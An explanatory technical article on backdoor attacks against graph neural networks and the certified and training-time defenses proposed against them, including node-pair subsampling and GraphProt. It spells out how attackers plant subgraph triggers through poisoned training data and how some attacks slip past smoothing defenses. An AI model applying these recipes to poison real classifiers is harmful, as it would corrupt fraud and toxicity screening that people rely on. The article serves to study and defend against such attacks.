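# Certified and training-time defenses against backdoors in graph neural networks

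## How graph backdoors work and what a certificate promises

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model outputs a label the attacker chose, called the target label. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where a trigger might be a sticker on a stop sign. They later built the same kind of attack on graph neural networks, which people use to screen molecules, financial transactions and social-media accounts. Some defenses, called certified defenses, come with a proof that a trigger below a stated size cannot change a prediction. Others, applied during training, are meant to stop the network from learning the backdoor.

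### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join some pairs of them. In the graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Each node usually has a list of numbers, called its features, which might encode the type of atom.

A graph neural network (GNN) computes on a graph by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbors, a procedure known as message passing. Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, write one round of it as

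$$Z^{(k)} = \mathrm{Aggregate}\left(A,\, Z^{(k-1)};\, \theta^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $A$ is a table of which nodes share an edge, $Z^{(k)}$ holds one vector per node after round $k$ (usually starting from the node features), and $\theta^{(k)}$ holds the learned weights. In a graph convolutional network, one of the standard designs, "aggregate" means averaging a node's vector with its neighbors' vectors and then applying a learned transformation. If a node's only feature is 0 and its two neighbors both have 1, averaging changes its value to 2/3. After two rounds, a node's vector depends on everything within two steps of it, so a few new neighbors can change it a lot.

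In graph classification, the network predicts one label for a whole graph. It pools the final node vectors into a single vector, which a classifier maps to a label, such as "toxic" or "harmless" for a molecule. In node classification, the network predicts a label for each node. For example, Cora, a common test dataset, is a graph of 2,708 scientific papers and 5,429 citation links, and the network assigns each paper to one of seven subject classes.

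### The basic subgraph attack

*Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest graph backdoor. One of its test cases is detecting fake Twitter accounts. Each account becomes its own small graph, with the account, its followers and the people it follows as nodes. The GNN labels each graph "fake" or "genuine", and someone who runs fake accounts wants their graphs labelled "genuine".

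The attacker in this threat model can tamper with a small part of the training data, which is plausible when the training graphs come from users, and can also alter his own graphs at test time. He does not need to know which GNN the victim will train. He does need the network to stay accurate on ordinary graphs, because a defender who saw accuracy collapse on clean validation data might never deploy it. The attack then goes as follows:

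1. The attacker draws a random subgraph with $t$ nodes, joining each pair of nodes with a fixed probability. This subgraph is the trigger.
2. He picks a few training graphs. In each one he chooses $t$ nodes at random and replaces the connections among them with those of the trigger. The graph keeps all its nodes, and only the wiring among the chosen ones changes.
3. He relabels these graphs with the target label, and the victim trains a GNN on the whole dataset in the usual way.
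4. At test time he inserts the trigger into any graph that he wants misclassified.

The relabeled graphs share the trigger, and little else in them predicts the target label, so the easiest way for the network to fit them is to associate the trigger with that label.

By default, Zhang and colleagues give the trigger 20% of the average number of nodes per graph, connect each pair of trigger nodes with probability 0.8, and poison 5% of the training graphs. The Twitter graphs have 63 nodes on average, so the trigger has 13 nodes, and the attacker poisons about 49 of the 987 training graphs. The Bitcoin transaction graphs have under 12 nodes on average, and the trigger has only three.

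The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results without any defense. Its last four rows cover only test graphs whose true class is not the target class. COLLAB is a set of researchers' collaboration networks that the GNN sorts into three fields of physics.

| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean graphs, clean training data | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy on clean graphs, poisoned training data | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
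| Share given the target label: no tampering | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Same share: poisoned training data, no trigger at test time | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Same share: clean training data, trigger at test time | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Same share: poisoned training data and trigger at test time | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

On Twitter, the attack succeeds 82% of the time and lowers accuracy only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.69. The paper elsewhere gives 0.67 for the same setting, but with 494 test graphs, differences of 0.02 are about the size of the sampling error. Neither half of the attack has much effect on its own there. On Bitcoin, however, the untampered model already classifies 40% of illicit transactions as legitimate, and on COLLAB, the trigger alone sends 52% of graphs to the target label even when the training data are clean. A success rate of 0.75 therefore overstates how much of the damage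 the backdoor causes.

The trigger's exact structure hardly matters. When the attacker draws a new random subgraph of the same size and density for every graph, the success rate on Twitter is still 0.81. The trigger's position matters more. Success drops to 0.28 if the trigger replaces the most densely connected nodes, presumably because replacing one dense cluster with another changes the graph little.

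Xi and colleagues made the attack stronger by training a small neural network to design a separate trigger for each graph. They also changed how the backdoor reaches the victim. The attacker publishes a ready-made GNN with altered weights, and the victim builds it into a larger system and fine-tunes it, possibly on clean data. In graph classification, the attack succeeded more than 91.4% of the time, with an accuracy loss below 1.4%.

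### Backdoors in node classification

Node classification usually involves one large graph, and the attacker typically adds nodes to it without changing the existing edges. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a general scheme in which the attacker connects a small group of trigger nodes to each of a few chosen nodes and gives the chosen nodes the target label, so the model trains on mislabeled examples. Later, the attacker attaches a trigger to any new node he wants misclassified. On a social network, the trigger nodes could be fake accounts that link to a user, and the false labels could come from malicious user reports. On OGB-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, the paper's own attack poisoned 160 nodes with triggers of at most three nodes each and succeeded about 97% of the time.

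Three trigger nodes can matter even in a graph of 169,343 nodes because their effect depends on the size of a node's neighborhood. A paper in Cora has about four neighbors on average, so even one trigger node makes up a good part of the average the GNN computes. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) still uses three-node triggers by default. Its defender sees the poisoned graph but does not know the target label, the trigger nodes or the nodes they are attached to. Some newer attacks add no nodes. *SPEAR*, discussed in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026), hides the trigger in node features and leaves the edges unchanged.

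The attacks of Zhang and colleagues and of Dai and colleagues use dirty-label poisoning, which changes training labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters graphs or features but leaves every label unchanged, so a defender cannot find the poison by looking for wrong labels.

### How papers measure attacks and defenses

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that a model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs with a different true label that the model assigns to the target label. A good backdoor keeps both high, while a good defense keeps clean accuracy high and lowers the attack success rate toward that of an untampered model, which is 0.19 on Twitter.

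Papers use "backdoor accuracy" for two different measures. Zhang and colleagues (2021) use it for the backdoored model's accuracy on clean graphs, also called clean accuracy. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses it for attack success, which is how often triggered graphs get the target label. (In federated learning, many clients train one shared model without pooling their data.) A backdoor accuracy of 0.90 is therefore good for the user in the first sense but very bad in the second.

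Certified defenses are also measured by certified accuracy. A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same under every change within a stated budget. Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof. Suppose a model classifies 70 of 100 test graphs correctly, and for 40 of those the proof covers any change of up to five edges. Certified accuracy at five edges is then 40%, and no attacker who changes at most five edges can push accuracy on those 100 graphs below that. Real attacks may leave accuracy much higher.

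Some budgets limit the number of nodes rewired, and others limit the number of edges changed. Rewiring the connections among $t$ nodes can change as many as $t(t-1)/2$ edges. A five-edge budget therefore covers every possible three-node trigger but not every four-node trigger, which could change six edges. The 13-node Twitter trigger could change up to 78.

### Three kinds of certificate

Let $g(x; D)$ be the label that a classifier trained on data $D$ gives to a test input $x$, and let $D'$ and $x'$ be versions of $D$ and $x$ that an attacker has changed within the budget. Certificates for GNNs differ in which of $D$ and $x$ the attacker may change.

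- **Fixed-model certificate:** $g(x'; D') = g(x; D')$. Training is over and the model may well contain a backdoor. The proof covers changes to the test input only. Zhang and colleagues' defense is of this kind, as are that of Yang and colleagues in the federated setting and *GraphProt* (2025), which shields a graph model without needing details of its internals.
- **Training-set certificate:** $g(x; D') = g(x; D)$. Poisoning the training data within the budget does not change the label of this particular test input. Li (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, gives an example that covers edges, nodes and node features.
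- **Joint certificate:** $g(x'; D') = g(x; D)$. The proof covers poisoned training data and a triggered test input together. In Kato, Meguro and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Noise Based Robustness Certification Against Backdoor Attacks in Graph Neural Networks*, the attacker has two budgets, one for how many training graphs he poisons and one for how many edges he flips in each graph.

Papers also differ in how they use the word "backdoor". *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) uses it only for attacks on training and test data together, so its "backdoor certificate" covers both jointly. Zhang and colleagues call their defense a certified defense against backdoors, although its proof does not involve the training data.

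The table of undefended results gives a rough estimate of how far each type of certificate would reduce the attacker's success if it covered every test graph at the full size of the attack. On Twitter, a fixed-model certificate would reduce it from 0.82 to 0.28, because the backdoored network would treat triggered graphs exactly as it treats clean ones. A training-set certificate would reduce it to 0.24, the rate the trigger achieves against a cleanly trained network, and a joint certificate would reduce it to 0.19. On COLLAB the corresponding rates are 0.37, 0.52 and 0.25, respectively, so a training-set certificate would be the weakest of the three by some distance. These figures are indications at best, because a certified defense usually replaces the plain GNN with a different classifier that has its own error rates.

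A certificate can protect a model that already has a backdoor, because a backdoor is useful to an attacker only if adding the trigger changes the output. Suppose the backdoored Twitter model labels a fake account "fake" when the graph is clean, and the certificate covers triggers of up to four nodes. The backdoor remains in the weights, but the account still gets "fake" after the attacker inserts any four-node trigger, including the one the network learned during training. The proof holds however the backdoor got there, whether through poisoned data or through altered weights of the sort Xi and colleagues used.

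The same reasoning applies to a graph that already contains a trigger. If the defender certifies its label against four-node triggers, and the attacker's trigger had at most four nodes, the clean original lies within the certified range and would have received the same label. If the trigger was larger, the model may wrongly label the triggered graph "genuine", and a valid certificate may then show that small changes would not alter that label.

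A fixed-model certificate also does not guarantee that the label is right. It proves that a label is stable, whether or not the label is correct, and the backdoored Twitter model misclassifies 31% of clean graphs. Poisoning caused some of those errors. Even without a trigger, it raised the share of fake accounts labeled "genuine" from 0.19 to 0.28, an effect that a fixed-model certificate does not cover.

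Poisoning can also reduce the size of trigger a certificate covers. Fixed-model certificates for GNNs typically use a majority vote over randomized copies or separate parts of the test graph, and the size of trigger they cover depends on the winning label's lead. If poisoned training moves some of those votes toward the target label, the lead narrows. The proof remains correct but covers only smaller triggers, and the defender can't tell from it how large they would have been with clean training data.

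### Why researchers wanted proofs

New attacks have soon defeated defenses without proofs. Dai and colleagues noticed that the triggers of earlier attacks tended to connect nodes with very different features, so a defender could delete such edges. On Pubmed, another citation graph, this cut the success rate of Xi and colleagues' attack from 86.6% to 28.1%. Dai and colleagues then introduced an attack whose trigger nodes resemble the nodes they attach to, and it succeeded 92.9% of the time against the same pruning.

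A year later, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) defeated that attack too in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*. They trained a network to reconstruct the graph and removed the 3% of nodes it reconstructed worst. Because trigger nodes were conspicuous outliers, this reduced the success rate of both earlier attacks to zero on Pubmed. They then built triggers that imitate typical nodes, which kept a success rate of 91.8% under the same filter.

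Researchers have had less of this back-and-forth over graph classification, but simple defenses have not worked well there either. Zhang, Jia and colleagues searched each Twitter graph for a suspiciously dense subgraph and deleted its edges. The search matched the trigger in only 5% of cases. The attack still succeeded 77% of the time, and accuracy on clean graphs fell to 0.58. In the federated setting, Yang and colleagues trained a backdoored Bitcoin model on clean graphs for another 200 rounds, and the success rate of a four-node trigger fell from 0.99 to 0.95.

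Newer training-time defenses are much better, but the pattern has not clearly ended. RIGBD, which isolates poisoned nodes before the final training run, works well against a wide range of subgraph triggers, but *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* finds it less reliable when the trigger is in node features. PRAETORIAN, the 2026 defense from *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, cuts the average attack success rate to 0.55%. Its designers also attacked it, and on Cora they exceeded 80% success only by injecting many trigger nodes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks they tried.

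A certificate's proof covers every trigger within the budget, including those nobody has designed yet. Knowing exactly how the defense works therefore doesn't help an attacker who stays within the budget. An attacker can still exceed it with a larger trigger. How much the budget constrains attackers depends on how the certified sizes compare with the triggers they already use, such as 13 rewired nodes in a Twitter graph or three new nodes in a citation network.

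## Randomized subsampling of node pairs: the first certificate

The paper that introduced the subgraph attack also proposed a certified defense against it. Zhang and colleagues took the method from image classification, where *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) used it to defend against an attacker who changes a few pixels. The defender makes many copies of the input, erases most of each copy at random, runs the classifier on each, and counts each prediction as a vote. If the attacker changed only a small part of the input, most copies lack that part, so it cannot affect their votes.

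The result is a fixed-model certificate, so it covers only changes to the test graph.

### Voting on thinned copies of the graph

A graph with $n$ nodes has $N = n(n-1)/2$ pairs of nodes, and each pair either has an edge or does not. The graph's edges can therefore be written as a list of $N$ ones and zeros, which has six entries for a four-node graph. A small trigger changes only a few entries, just as a small sticker changes only a few pixels of a photograph.

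To classify a test graph, the defender goes through these steps:

1. Draw $z$ of the $N$ pairs at random, where $z$ is a fixed fraction $\beta$ of $N$, rounded up.
2. Keep the drawn pairs as they are and set all other entries to 0, meaning "no edge". Every node stays in the graph, though some may lose all their edges.
3. Recompute any node feature that depends on the edges.
4. Let the GNN, here called the base classifier, label this thinned copy.
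5. Repeat until there are $d$ labels, and output the most frequent one. The whole procedure is the smoothed classifier.

Zhang and colleagues use $\beta = 10\%$ and $d = 100$ by default. An average Twitter graph has 63 nodes and 1,953 pairs, about half of which are edges. Each copy therefore keeps 196 pairs, including about 100 of the roughly 1,000 edges.

The proof fails without step 3, which is easy to overlook. The only node feature in these datasets is the node's degree, or number of edges. If the defender computed degrees from the full graph, a trigger edge would still raise the degrees of its two endpoints in copies that had dropped the edge, and this could change the GNN's output.

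The graph version also loses information that the image version keeps. Levine and Feizi mark erased pixels with a "null" value, so the network can distinguish a missing pixel from a black one. In a thinned graph, a dropped pair looks the same as a pair that was never connected. This does not weaken the proof, but it makes the GNN's task harder.

### Why a small trigger cannot change the vote

Suppose a trigger changes $m$ of the $N$ pairs. A random draw of $z$ pairs misses all of them with probability

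$$q = \binom{N-m}{z} \Big/ \binom{N}{z}$$

The denominator counts every possible draw, and the numerator counts the draws that use only unchanged pairs.

Suppose we apply the same draw to the clean graph and to the triggered graph. If the draw misses the trigger, the two thinned copies are identical, so the GNN must give them the same label. Only the other draws, a share $1-q$ of the total, can produce different labels. In the worst case, all of them produce the winning label on the clean graph and a rival label on the triggered one.

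Let $p$ be a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote on the clean graph. Its share on the triggered graph is then at least $p - (1-q)$. The label is sure to win again if this is above one half, which means $q > 1.5 - p$. A trigger with $T$ nodes changes at most $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, so the certified trigger size is the largest $T$ for which

$$\binom{N - T(T-1)/2}{z} \Big/ \binom{N}{z} > 1.5 - p$$

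The argument needs no knowledge of where the trigger is or what it looks like.

This generality makes the certificate pessimistic, because the proof treats any copy that contains even one trigger pair as lost to the attacker. On images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi's median certificate covered changes to 8 pixels, while the attack they ran against the same classifier needed to change a median of 31. Some of that gap may reflect a weak attack, but a trigger somewhat larger than the certified size will often fail too.

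### Estimating the winning share

The vote share in the proof is the share over all possible draws, and there are far too many to try. The defender sees only $d$ of them and has to allow for luck. Zhang and colleagues do this with the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to bound a probability from a count. If $k$ of the $d$ copies voted for the winning label, the lower bound $p$ is the solution of

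$$\sum_{j=k}^{d} \binom{d}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{d-j} = \alpha$$

The left side is the chance of getting $k$ or more votes when the true share is $p$. The paper sets $\alpha = 0.001$, so a confidence of 0.999 means that if the true share were $p$ or lower, a count this high would occur at most one time in a thousand.

When all $d$ copies agree, the equation reduces to $p^d = \alpha$, so $p = \alpha^{1/d}$. With 100 copies, $p = 0.001^{1/100} \approx 0.933$, so even a unanimous vote proves only that the true share is at least 93.3%. With 90 votes out of 100, the bound drops to about 78%.

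Sampling leaves two small gaps in the guarantee. The first is that the proof concerns the exact vote, while the deployed classifier uses a sample. If a trigger pushes the winning label's true share down to 51%, the certificate still holds, but a vote of 100 copies could easily pick a different label. Levine and Feizi handle this by letting the classifier abstain when the vote is too close.

The other gap is that Zhang and colleagues describe using the same $d$ copies to choose the winning label and to bound its share of the votes, whereas Levine and Feizi choose the label with 1,000 copies and compute the bound from 10,000 fresh ones. Reusing the votes makes the bound slightly optimistic. With two classes, it can at most double the error rate of 0.001.

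### A worked example

The numbers in this example come from the formula, not from experiments. For a Twitter graph with 63 nodes, $N = 1{,}953$ and $z = 196$. If all 100 copies agree, then $p = 0.933$, and $q$ must be above $1.5 - 0.933 = 0.567$.

| Trigger nodes | Pairs the trigger can change | Chance that a copy misses them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.728 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.530 |
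| 5 | 10 | 0.346 |
| 13 | 78 | 0.0002 |

The certified trigger size is three nodes. Any count from 90 to 100 votes gives the same size, and 76 to 89 votes certify two nodes. Below 76 votes, the certificate guarantees nothing, since a one-node "trigger" has no pairs to change.

More copies help very little. With unlimited samples and a unanimous vote, $p$ would be 1 and $q$ would need to be above 0.5, which allows four nodes. About 230 unanimous copies are enough for four nodes, and no number of copies is enough for five.

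The reason is easier to see in an approximation. Each trigger pair escapes the draw with probability of about $1-\beta$, so

$$q \approx (1-\beta)^{T(T-1)/2}$$

The limit on certified trigger size does not depend on the size of the graph. At the default settings it is three nodes, whether the graph has 63 nodes or 6,000. The exponent grows with the square of $T$, so doubling the certified size means cutting $\beta$ to roughly a quarter. This makes graphs harder to protect than images. A budget of eight changed entries covers any eight pixels, but only a four-node trigger.

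The defender's main option is to keep fewer pairs. The next table shows what this would require for the same 63-node graph. The edge column assumes the average density of the Twitter graphs.

| Share of pairs kept | Pairs kept | Edges in a typical copy | Certified nodes, 100 unanimous copies | Certified nodes, unlimited unanimous copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 391 | 204 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 196 | 103 | 3 | 4 |
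| 5% | 98 | 51 | 5 | 5 |
| 2% | 40 | 21 | 7 | 8 |
| 1% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.8% | 16 | 8 | 12 | 13 |

Covering the 13-node trigger of the default Twitter attack would require keeping about 16 of the 1,953 pairs. A copy would then have around eight edges scattered over 63 nodes. Since $q$ is only 0.52 at that setting, the GNN would have to give the same label to more than 98% of such copies. A GNN seems unlikely to recognize a fake account that reliably from eight edges.

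A larger graph would not raise the limit of 16 pairs per copy if the trigger grew in proportion. A trigger on a fifth of the nodes covers about 4% of the pairs in any large graph, so 16 sampled pairs all miss it with probability $0.96^{16} \approx 0.52$.

Small graphs look better by this measure. The certificate can cover the default three-node trigger on Bitcoin. In a 12-node graph, if the defender keeps 7 of the 66 node pairs in each copy, 92 votes out of 100 are enough to certify the label against changes to three nodes. But a typical copy of a Bitcoin graph then contains only two or three edges, so such a large majority for the right label may be rare.

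### Training on thinned graphs

A defender can smooth any GNN this way, but one trained on whole graphs does badly on thinned ones. Each copy has a tenth of the original edges and about a tenth of the original node degrees, so it is unlike the graphs the GNN was trained on. On Twitter, the smoothed version of an ordinary, cleanly trained GNN had an accuracy of 0.48, which is no better than chance because the two classes are almost equal in size. After poisoning, the smoothed GNN labeled 97% of triggered fake accounts "genuine", compared with 82% without smoothing.

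Zhang and colleagues fixed this by training on thinned graphs as well. For each batch, the training algorithm draws a fresh random subset of node pairs from every graph, deletes the edges outside that subset, and updates the weights on the result. The smoothed classifier's accuracy on Twitter rose from 0.48 to 0.71 with clean training data, and from 0.43 to 0.69 with poisoned data. The attack success rate fell from 0.97 to 0.35.

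The plain GNN also achieves an accuracy of 0.71 on Twitter, so discarding nine tenths of the pairs did not measurably lower accuracy there. On some datasets it will. When Levine and Feizi kept 45 of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits, accuracy was 96.7%, against 99.1% for an ordinary network. With 5 pixels it was 32%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, keeping 75 of 1,024 pixels lowered accuracy from 93% to 78%.

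The proof holds for any base classifier, whether or not it was trained on thinned graphs. Training on thinned graphs increases the majority for the correct label, but someone who downloads a finished GNN and cannot retrain it can only use the version that scored 0.48.

### Results against the subgraph attack

Zhang and colleagues tested the defense against their own attack on a graph isomorphism network, a type of GNN. With the default 13-node trigger on Twitter, smoothing lowered the attack success rate by 0.39 and accuracy by 0.02. The undefended success rate was 0.82, so the defended rate should be 0.43, but they report 0.35 for the same settings in their comparison of training methods. The difference is about 20 of the 245 fake accounts in the test set. Both rates are above the 0.28 that poisoning achieves without any trigger.

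The certificate does not explain this improvement, because the trigger has 13 nodes and the certified trigger size is much smaller. For every Twitter graph, the certified size was below 10% of the average number of nodes, which means six at most, and the formula limits it to three at these settings. The drop of 0.39 is therefore an experimental result about one attack, and a different 13-node trigger might be more effective.

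A rough calculation suggests why smoothing helped anyway. A copy keeps about 8 of the trigger's 78 pairs. Since the trigger has a density of 0.8, around six of those pairs are edges, compared with about four if the 13 nodes were ordinary. Two extra edges among a hundred give the GNN only a faint signal.

Larger triggers leave a stronger signal, and smoothing soon stops helping. With a trigger of 19 nodes, 30% of the average graph size, the attack succeeded 90% of the time without a defense, and smoothing reduced that by less than one percentage point. The defender trains on thinned versions of the poisoned graphs, so the network can presumably learn to recognize a thinned trigger once enough of it survives. An attacker who expects this defense can rewire six more nodes, and clean accuracy is still only three percentage points lower than that of a cleanly trained GNN.

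Raising $\beta$ increased accuracy but let more attacks through, because each copy contained more of the graph and more of the trigger. The number of copies hardly affected accuracy or attack success once it was above ten. But ten copies are too few for the certificate. Ten unanimous votes give $p = 0.001^{1/10} \approx 0.501$, so $q$ would have to exceed 0.999, and at $\beta = 10\%$ changing even one pair lowers $q$ to about 0.9.

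### Stronger attacks against smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the general name for voting over randomized copies, became a common defense to test new graph backdoors against. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) still includes it in its comparison of defenses. Several attack papers report that their attacks defeat it, but most tested something other than the node-pair certificate.

Xi and colleagues tested smoothing against their graph trojaning attack (GTA). The victim in this test took a GNN pre-trained on a large collection of molecules and adapted it to detect toxic ones. Their smoothing removes whole nodes, as *GraphProt* later did, and sets some features of the remaining nodes to zero. At $\beta = 0.8$, for example, it removes 20% of the nodes and zeroes 20% of the features of the rest. Lowering $\beta$ reduced both the attack's success and clean accuracy, and Xi and colleagues concluded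 that smoothing may not be a workable defense.

But they applied it only at test time, without training the GNN on thinned graphs. The Twitter results show how much accuracy such training can recover, so the trade-off they found is probably worse than it had to be.

The node-pair certificate would not cover GTA even if every copy voted the same way, because GTA also rewrites the features of its trigger nodes, and the list of node pairs does not include features. GTA's default trigger in this task has three nodes, which looks small enough for the certificate when only node pairs are counted.

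*Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (Yang, De Vel and colleagues, 2022) introduced TRAP, an attack that is a much closer match. It has no fixed subgraph. The attacker trains his own GNN and uses its gradients to find the five edges whose addition or removal pushes a given graph furthest toward the target label. He changes those edges, relabels the graph and adds it to the training data. The victim may use a different GNN.

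Yang and colleagues tested TRAP against a defense that subsamples the graph structure with $\beta = 10\%$, and trained the GNN on subsampled graphs. The table compares a plain graph convolutional network with the defended one.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, plain | Clean accuracy, defended | Attack success, plain | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANKENSTEIN (molecules) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
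| Fingerprint | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| PROTEINS | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| WinMal (Windows programs) | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

On two of the four datasets, the defended classifier is less accurate than always guessing the larger class, which would score 0.55 on FRANKENSTEIN and 0.60 on PROTEINS. The large fall in attack success on FRANKENSTEIN is therefore no evidence that smoothing removed the backdoor. Accuracy held up much better on the other two datasets, but attack success fell by only 0.09 and 0.10. On Fingerprint, where the test included at most 73 triggered graphs, the drop amounts to about six graphs.

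Yang and colleagues explain the result by saying that TRAP changes so little of the graph that subsampling cannot completely destroy the trigger. But the proof implies that a smaller change is easier to defend against, because more of the subsampled copies contain none of it. With five changed pairs and $\beta = 10\%$, about 59% of the copies of a large graph contain none of the changes and get exactly the label they would have had without the trigger. In the exact vote, TRAP can then flip only those graphs whose winning label had a share of about 91% or less without the trigger. So the remaining successes on WinMal must come from graphs with divided votes, or from graphs that the poisoned model would have given the target label anyway. The results do not show how many successes are of each kind, because they include no success rate for the same graphs without a trigger.

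The test also used only ten copies per graph, which is too few to certify anything. With 100 copies and a unanimous vote, the formula covers up to five changed pairs and no more in all but very small graphs, so TRAP's default budget is right at the certificate's limit. An experiment with at least 100 copies could have shown how many graphs can be certified against five changed pairs.

*BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) describes a newer attack that plants three triggers at once, each with its own target label. Each trigger is a group of new nodes that the attacker attaches to the graph, by default through a single edge, without changing the original edges. Khan and colleagues tested the attack against a smoothed classifier that votes over 100 noisy copies of each graph. On graphs made from handwritten digits, average attack success stayed above 90% while the noise cut accuracy from 90%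 to 60%. On graphs made from CIFAR-10 photographs, attack success stayed around 80% while accuracy fell by about half. It also stayed around 80% on ENZYMES, a set of protein graphs, while accuracy fell to 35%. On two sets of Reddit discussion graphs, attack success was about 99% at every noise level.

They present this as robustness against a certified defense, but their experiment doesn't test the node-pair certificate. Their smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the node features and deletes no edges, so every noisy copy contains all of the trigger's edges. The Reddit result is expected, since those graphs have no features apart from node degree and the GNN relies mainly on their structure. The node-pair certificate would not apply to BadImplant anyway, because it assumes that the attacker rewires existing nodes and adds none.

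Some attacks change node features and leave the edges alone. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 94% under randomized smoothing, more than seven points higher than earlier attacks. For graph classification, the attack's trigger changes only the features of randomly chosen nodes, within limits that keep the values plausible, so its size measured in node pairs is zero. But the proof requires the thinned copies of the clean and triggered graphs to be identical, and their features now differ. A graph with a certified trigger size of three nodes can therefore still change its label when this attacker alters the features of a single node.

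## GraphProt: sampling nodes from the test graph

GraphProt, a defense from 2025, samples whole nodes instead of node pairs, so it can also protect node features. When a sample leaves out a trigger node, it also leaves out that node's features and edges.

The defense suits a company that rents a graph classifier from a provider it does not fully trust. The company can submit graphs and read the model's labels, but it cannot inspect the weights, retrain the model or obtain clean training data. The attacker may have controlled the whole training process. *GraphProt* adds a fixed-model certificate to the method described in an earlier version of the paper, *Defense-as-a-Service* (2024).

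### Filtering, sampling and voting

The defender classifies a test graph as follows:

1. Divide the nodes into two groups by structure, using spectral clustering, which looks for groups with few edges between them. Mark the smaller group as suspicious.
2. Divide the nodes into two groups again, this time by their features, using a Gaussian mixture model, which fits two bell-shaped clouds to the data. Mark the smaller group here too.
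3. Delete the nodes that are in both of the smaller groups.
4. Draw $K$ samples from the remaining nodes, keep the edges among the nodes of each sample, and ask the GNN for a label for each one.
5. Output the most frequent label.

The filter in the first three steps relies on trigger nodes having unusual connections or features. Both clustering methods always return two groups, so even a clean graph can lose nodes.

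GraphProt has three versions, which differ in how they draw samples. GraphProt-R draws a fixed share of the remaining nodes at random, 20% by default. GraphProt-T runs spectral clustering again to divide the nodes into several groups and draws one node from each. A compact trigger probably falls mostly into one group, so few samples should contain more than one trigger node. GraphProt-TF draws nodes as GraphProt-T does and also sets a random 20% of the features to zero.

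In GraphProt-T, the number of groups is the number of nodes divided by the number of votes $K$, rounded down. A 16-node graph therefore gives three groups when $K=5$ and none when $K$ is above 16. Yet the paper reports results for up to 22 votes on molecules of about this size, so the code presumably uses a different rule in those cases.

An ordinary GNN seems to work better on these samples than on thinned graphs. A random fifth of the nodes, with all the edges among them, is on average as dense as the whole graph, whereas keeping a tenth of the node pairs cuts the density to a tenth. On AIDS, a dataset of molecules, *Defense-as-a-Service* reports 92.4% accuracy for an untampered model and 88.3% with GraphProt-R, without retraining.

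AIDS may be an easy case, though. Its molecules have about 16 atoms on average, so a sample has three. If a molecule has 16 bonds among its 120 pairs of atoms, three random atoms have only 0.4 bonds among them on average. The GNN must rely mostly on the atoms' features, and a task that depends more on structure would probably lose more accuracy.

### The two certificates

Both certificates are for GraphProt-R. Suppose the attacker alters $r$ of the graph's $n$ nodes, changing their features or the edges among them, and the defender builds each sample from $s$ random draws with replacement. The chance that every draw misses the trigger is

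$$q = \left(\frac{n-r}{n}\right)^s$$

As with node pairs, only the other samples, a share $1-q$, can change their votes, at worst from the winning label to the runner-up. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's. The winner is safe if its lead is more than $2(1-q)$, which means

$$2\left(\frac{n-r}{n}\right)^s > 2 - (p_A - p_B)$$

With two classes, this is the same rule as for node pairs, $q > 1.5 - p_A$.

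*GraphProt* prints the condition with a 1 on the right-hand side instead of the 2, apparently by mistake. If the vote is unanimous, the printed version would certify a 16-node graph against an attacker who alters 15 of its nodes, even though at $s=3$ more than 99.9% of the samples would contain an altered node.

The other certificate covers triggers made of new nodes. Leaving out two tiny rounding terms, the condition in *GraphProt* is

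$$\max_{n_\Delta \le n+r}\left[\left(\frac{n_\Delta}{n}\right)^s - 2\left(\frac{n_\Delta-r}{n}\right)^s\right] + 1 - (p_A-p_B) < 0$$

where $n_\Delta$ is the number of nodes after the attack. Setting $n_\Delta = n$ gives the condition for existing nodes, with the 2. If the attacker only adds nodes, then $n_\Delta = n+r$, and the condition becomes

$$\left(\frac{n+r}{n}\right)^s < 1 + p_A - p_B$$

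The formula comes from a defense against poisoned training data. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) trained many models on random samples of the training set and took a majority vote of their predictions. GraphProt samples nodes from the test graph instead of training examples.

The odds of drawing a sample with no poisoned data are much less favorable for graphs. Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of handwritten-digit images against 100 poisoned examples in a training set of 60,000. Each model was trained on 100 random examples, which had an 85% chance of including none of the poisoned ones. In a 16-node graph, by contrast, a three-node trigger makes up almost a fifth of the nodes.

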